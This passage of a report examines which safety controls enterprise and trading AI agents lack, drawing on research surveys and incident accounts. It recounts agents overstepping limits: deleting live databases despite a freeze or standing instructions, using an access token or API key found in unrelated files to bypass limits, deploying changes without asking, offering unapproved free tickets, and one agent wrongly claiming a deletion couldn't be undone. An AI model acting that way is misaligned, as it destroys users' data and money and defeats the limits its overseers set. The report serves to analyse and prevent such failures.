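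The SEC has been less specific. Its chair, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that "people are still experimenting" with agents, as FedScoop's *SEC chair considers 'innovation exemption' for in-house AI testing* reported. On May 27, Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to trade shares, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*, and several competitors launched similar products within weeks.

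These products already include some familiar controls. Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that Coinbase keeps the agent in a separate account and lets the customer limit its capital and the size of each trade. Robinhood also uses a separately funded account and notifies the customer of every trade, but it doesn't supervise or audit the agents, and the customer bears the losses. A separate account works as a budget, at least if it doesn't allow borrowing, because the agent can't spend more than the account holds, but the agent can still lose all of that money on a misunderstanding.

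In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes for such agents. They also asked whether using an outside agent changes a broker's obligations. Rule 15c3-5 covers orders that customers send through a broker's connection, so the broker's own limits should apply whether a person or an agent chose the trade. But those limits are meant to catch errors and protect the broker's finances and the market, and an agent's $2,000 purchase of the wrong stock could pass all of them.

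In October, the head of the SEC's investment management division told investment advisers not to wait for AI guidance, because it might be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*).

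## Which controls enterprise deployments lack

Missing controls are hard to count because companies don't have to disclose them. A retailer that gives an agent a refund tool, for example, doesn't have to tell anyone what limits it has set, whereas US brokers must review their trading controls every year and have the chief executive certify them. Researchers have studied what vendors publish, what developers report and what open-source code contains. Accounts of incidents give more detail, but they cover only the failures that somebody chose to write about, and some of the writers sell the control that was missing.

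### What researchers have counted

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documents on 30 widely used agents, 13 of which are platforms for automating business work. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only notified users who had reached a rate limit. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, could run autonomously, with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A retailer using one of these platforms, for example, couldn't stop its refund agent without also stopping the one that books deliveries.

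The researchers didn't test the products, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, so some products may have a stop button that isn't documented. The study also covers products as sold, and customers can add their own controls. But a retailer would be unwise to rely on a stop button that the vendor hasn't documented.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Most of these companies controlled their agents by giving them little freedom. Of the systems with an answer on this point, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows in which developers had fixed the sequence of steps in advance. One agent could only read the production system and write bug reports for engineers.

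Many of these systems may not have needed a velocity monitor, because a person who looks at the work every few steps does much of the same job. The control is missing when a company later lets the agent run for longer without replacing those checks. Few respondents seemed to be preparing for that. Asked for their top development priority, 38% chose core technical performance, 17% compliance and 3% governance. The interviewed teams put correctness ahead of security and relied on design choices such as read-only access.

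The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, and Pan and colleagues treat the results as qualitative evidence, not as rates for all companies. Their funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, which all sell AI products.

Studies of code and bug reports are more concrete but narrower. IAL-SCAN found 68 loops without a firm limit in public projects, and Khan's catalogue has 63 reports of overspending. Both concern the cost of running agents, not actions such as issuing refunds or sending emails.

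Surveys provide little evidence about which controls enterprise deployments lack. Fortune (2026) cites one in which a third of respondents said their AI projects ran over budget "mostly or always". This doesn't show that the projects lacked a spending cap, because poor planning can also cause overruns. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, which found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents, but that figure doesn't measure which controls they used. Staufer and colleagues also warn that such industry reports are prone to conflicts of interest.

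### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", but this was only an instruction to the model. According to SaaStr, the underlying cause was that the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which gave the agent direct access to live data during development. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands.

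A separate login for development would have prevented the loss, because an agent that can reach only a test copy can't delete the live database, whatever it concludes from an empty query. Replit later began separating the test and live databases, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The agent had told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data.

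*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post by Alexey Grigorev, describes the second deletion. Grigorev runs the course platform DataTalks.Club and managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. On February 26, 2026, Grigorev asked Claude Code to set up a second website with the same Terraform configuration. Grigorev was using a new computer and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and started to build all of it again.

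Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed in the state file. Because the old file described the live platform, the command deleted the database, the network and the automatic backups.

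This is the clearest case of a missing state check, but simply comparing the state file with the real infrastructure would not have caught the problem, because the old file described the live platform correctly. A more useful check would have let the agent delete only what it had created that evening. A similar rule would have limited Lobstar Wilde's gift to the tokens it had just bought. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see, and the platform was back after about 24 hours.

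In the third case, on April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to PocketOS's founder (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent hit a credential error in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with one request to Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the live database and its backups. The agent had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked.

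Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), disputes this but concedes that broad tokens were the easiest to create. Abdelwahab also acknowledges a worse flaw. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but no time to undo one made through its API.

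These are the controls that might have helped:

| Control | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login limited to the task | Yes | Yes, if the two sites had separate accounts | Yes |
| Waiting period before deletion is final | Would have made recovery easier | Would have made recovery easier | Would have made recovery easier |
| State check | Unclear | Yes, against a list of that evening's additions | Yes, if it showed what the volume held |
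| Breaker, budget or velocity limit | No | No | No |

The last row suggests that counting actions is unlikely to prevent the worst accidents. Each time, a few commands did the damage, and those commands worked as designed. A gateway wouldn't have helped PocketOS either, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway.

Official records of such incidents are limited. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry, lists "significant data loss", although Railway says it recovered everything. Amazon Web Services had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let its Kiro coding tool make changes, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon attributes the outage to user error. An internal Amazon document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but CNBC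 reported that the phrase was removed before the meeting for which the document was written.

### Limits on the wrong quantity

Companies sometimes have a limit that doesn't cover what goes wrong. Around the end of 2025, a sales agent that SaaStr had bought from a vendor started its own marketing experiment, in which one version of the message offered free conference tickets that nobody had approved. The offer cost SaaStr more than $2,000 within minutes, and the vendor didn't notice. A cap on model spending wouldn't have helped, since a few emails cost almost nothing to write.

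A cap is harder to apply to offers made by email than to refunds, because an email has no amount field for software to check. SaaStr could have set its ticketing system to block free tickets unless a staff member had issued the code. Some customers would then have received emails promising tickets that the company refused to honor, which would have been embarrassing but cheaper than giving the tickets away.

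Even a cap on model spending, which is a simpler control, is often missing. Fortune reported in August that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving people access without usage caps. Both figures are second-hand, but both companies had plenty of engineers who could have built a cap.

When each transaction has a limit, it can be easy to overlook that the total has none. A Semafor journalist had let OpenAI's Codex app buy more credit automatically, $5 at a time, without restricting how often. The agent got stuck reviewing the same data over and over, and the small purchases added up. The retailer would have the same problem if it kept its $200 limit per refund but dropped its $25,000 daily budget.

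Some spending limits send alerts but don't stop the spending. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user splitting a large job among ten Codex sessions. One session reached the usage limit of the user's subscription, then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service with a key it found in the project's files. The scripts made 1,917 requests and cost about $453 in a day. The user had set a monthly spending limit of $600, but the July bill was $812.47. This is one user's report, though the figures come from a billing export. A company can check whether its own limit blocks spending by setting it to $1 on a test account and trying to spend $2.

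### Shared logins and tools without keys

When an agent uses a borrowed login, the service can't count the agent's actions separately. Railway's system treated the PocketOS deletion as it would have treated a request from an ordinary deployment script, because the token was valid and didn't identify who was using it. Railway therefore couldn't have applied a velocity limit to that agent alone. Revoking the token would have stopped the agent, but also anything else that relied on the token.

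It is not known how many companies share logins this way. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues gives its agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. This limits what the agent can reach, but the log will record both the agent's and the employee's actions under one name unless the software also records which of them acted. Outside services have even less information for identifying agents. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that websites can verify, while 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

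The evidence is weakest for write tools that accept no idempotency key or can't be read back reliably. Li's experiments show that adding keys prevents most duplicates, but Li chose which simulated services had keys, so the experiments can't show how many of a real company's tools lack them. Large payment companies such as Stripe accept keys, so the retailer should probably look first at its older internal systems.

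PocketOS shows why a second record matters. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe still had records of them and was still billing them. Without the Stripe records, Crane would have had little to reconcile the database with. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks.

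### Agents inside purchased software

An agent built into a sales or hosting product runs on the vendor's servers, so its actions may never reach the retailer's gateway. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot's Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

Vendors' descriptions of their controls aren't always reliable. According to Railway's post about the PocketOS deletion, its built-in agent stages all destructive operations for the user to review. But murphycrews's *Incident Report* on Railway's support forum describes the agent diagnosing a missing storage bucket when the user already had one. The agent then created another, overwrote the working credentials and deployed the change without asking. This is a single customer's complaint, but if it is accurate, either reading the existing settings or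 the promised review would have prevented the error.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for stopping such an agent. After the ticket giveaway, SaaStr had to push its vendor for a fix, paid the loss itself and complained that some of the vendor's staff tried to blame SaaStr. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later still couldn't get a clear answer on whether the data was recoverable. Even OpenAI, which has its own monitors, let a run continue for two and a half hours, partly because staff weren't sure whether it should stop.

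The retailer can keep some control over purchased agents by setting limits in the systems they act on. If a vendor's agent needs to issue store credit, the retailer can give it its own login with a daily maximum, and can revoke that login without having to reach the vendor at night.

### The $47,000 loop and the $1.6 million weekend

Two losses recur in articles about runaway agents. Ye and Tan repeat the first, in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces it to a Medium post that the website Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, names Teja Kusireddy as the source. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the account to GetOnStack,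 which was developing a product to prevent such failures.

The weekly bills of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 total $25,658, which is $21,342 short of the $47,000 loss. The difference could come from a fifth week, and Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed copy of the original, is consistent with that. But ZenML puts the whole loss within four weeks.

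A loss of $47,000 over eleven days is at least possible. It works out to about $178 an hour, which buys roughly a million tokens a minute at $3 per million. Agents would use that many by making ten calls a minute if they reread a conversation of 100,000 tokens each time.

Retellings have changed the details. Anhaia notes that Tech Startups gave the four agents job titles that aren't in the Medium post, and Carpenter (2026), *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, calls the exchange of questions a "retry loop". Anhaia insists that the figure is real but shows no invoice, so the only evidence for the amount is the word of a company with something to sell. A loop of this kind is plausible, and a daily cap would have stopped it on the first day it exceeded the cap.

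The second story is worse. It seems to start with Fuze's *The $1.6M Weekend* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells loop detection and budgets for agents. An unnamed company's agent was reviewing contracts when a legal document service returned a malformed response. The agent kept retrying from Friday afternoon to Monday morning and made 4,847 calls at $330 each. Those figures do multiply to $1.6 million, but little else fits:

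- The agent supposedly avoided a limit of 50 iterations by varying its queries. An iteration limit counts rounds whatever the wording. Rewording gets past a detector of repeated calls, which is a different control.
- The agent used 2.3 million tokens, or about 475 for each call to the document service. That is very little for an agent that reads contracts and rereads its own conversation.
- The team learned of the loss from an Amazon Web Services billing alert, though nearly all the money went to the document service.
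- Fuze's suggested fix is a ceiling of $50 per call. At $330 a call, it would have blocked the first legitimate review too.

Fuze names no company, customer or invoice. Nothing in the story is verified, and it is best read as an advertisement.

### Why the gaps persist

Enterprise deployments lack some controls partly because developers don't get them by default. Frameworks such as LangGraph come with a step limit, but it doesn't cap how much money an agent pays out. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, including Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer guardrails as optional modules that customers must set up themselves. In 17 of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, the team wrote its own agent software instead of using a framework, so it also had to build any budget or circuit breaker.

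Responsibility is also split. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product that neither the platform nor the customer can fully control or inspect. The same can happen within one company. At the retailer, the finance team knows what a normal day's refunds look like, but the engineers write the settings. Unless someone gets the two teams to talk, the engineers will cap token use because that is what they can measure.

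Another obstacle is the fear of turning away good customers, which isn't irrational. In Sigdel and Baral's benchmark, controls that refused few legitimate calls still cut task success by more than half. A manager whose bonus depends on completed cases would be tempted to switch such controls off, and the retailer might never find out what they would have prevented.

Old interfaces are the hardest to fix. Railway's old interface deleted data immediately because customers' deployment scripts had always relied on requests taking effect at once. In five of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, connecting to older systems with their security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it. If such a system doesn't accept idempotency keys, the retailer can't add them from outside, so it can only wait and check whether the action went through, or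 send the action to a clerk.

Sometimes people know the risk and accept it. Grigorev put both websites into one setup, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. SaaStr, whose database Replit's agent deleted, later published a post describing an agent with direct access to its database and the ability to change the live app. SaaStr plans to keep that agent in development mode permanently because it is more useful that way.

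### What hosting companies advise

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its service so that every deletion through its API has the same 48-hour delay as a deletion on its website. The delay also applies to deleting backups. Abdelwahab advises giving each token only the access its task needs and connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. A fixed set of tools limits which actions an agent can take, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" there is too strong.

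Crane wanted more, including a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person, and a published commitment on how quickly the host will recover lost data. The confirmation would have stopped this deletion, but it would also interrupt every automatic script that makes legitimate deletions, so the delay is probably the better default for most customers.

Railway's advice covers infrastructure, and Amazon Web Services' advice covers retries and idempotency keys. A retailer that followed both would still have to set its own daily limit on the refunds or free tickets an agent may give away.

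### Where lighter controls are enough

Some agents need fewer controls. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Fortune (2026) that agents are fine for simple, low-stakes work with a high tolerance for error, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight and picking out interesting items. Missing an item does little harm, so that agent needs a spending cap and a read-only login, and probably little else.

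The cost of controls supports this view. GetOnStack reported that its safeguards took six weeks and about 3,500 lines of code to build, and cost $800 a month to run before any agent did any work. GetOnStack sells a ready-made alternative, so it has reason to make the job sound hard, and Khan found that a four-line counter was enough for a single agent. Still, an $800-a-month system isn't worth running for an agent that could waste at most $50 a month.

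SaaStr makes a similar case from experience. It lost $2,000 on tickets in a year when, by its own estimate, two or three people and 20 agents did the work of more than 12 people, and it would accept the same trade-off again. That seems reasonable for a loss of this size. But the loss stayed at $2,000 because someone at SaaStr happened to be watching. A cap on free tickets would have taken almost no effort and made the trade-off much safer.

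The argument for lighter controls also depends on mistakes being reversible, which is easier to assume than to check. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both had backups, but in both cases the command that deleted the data also made the backups unavailable. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to confirm that it works.
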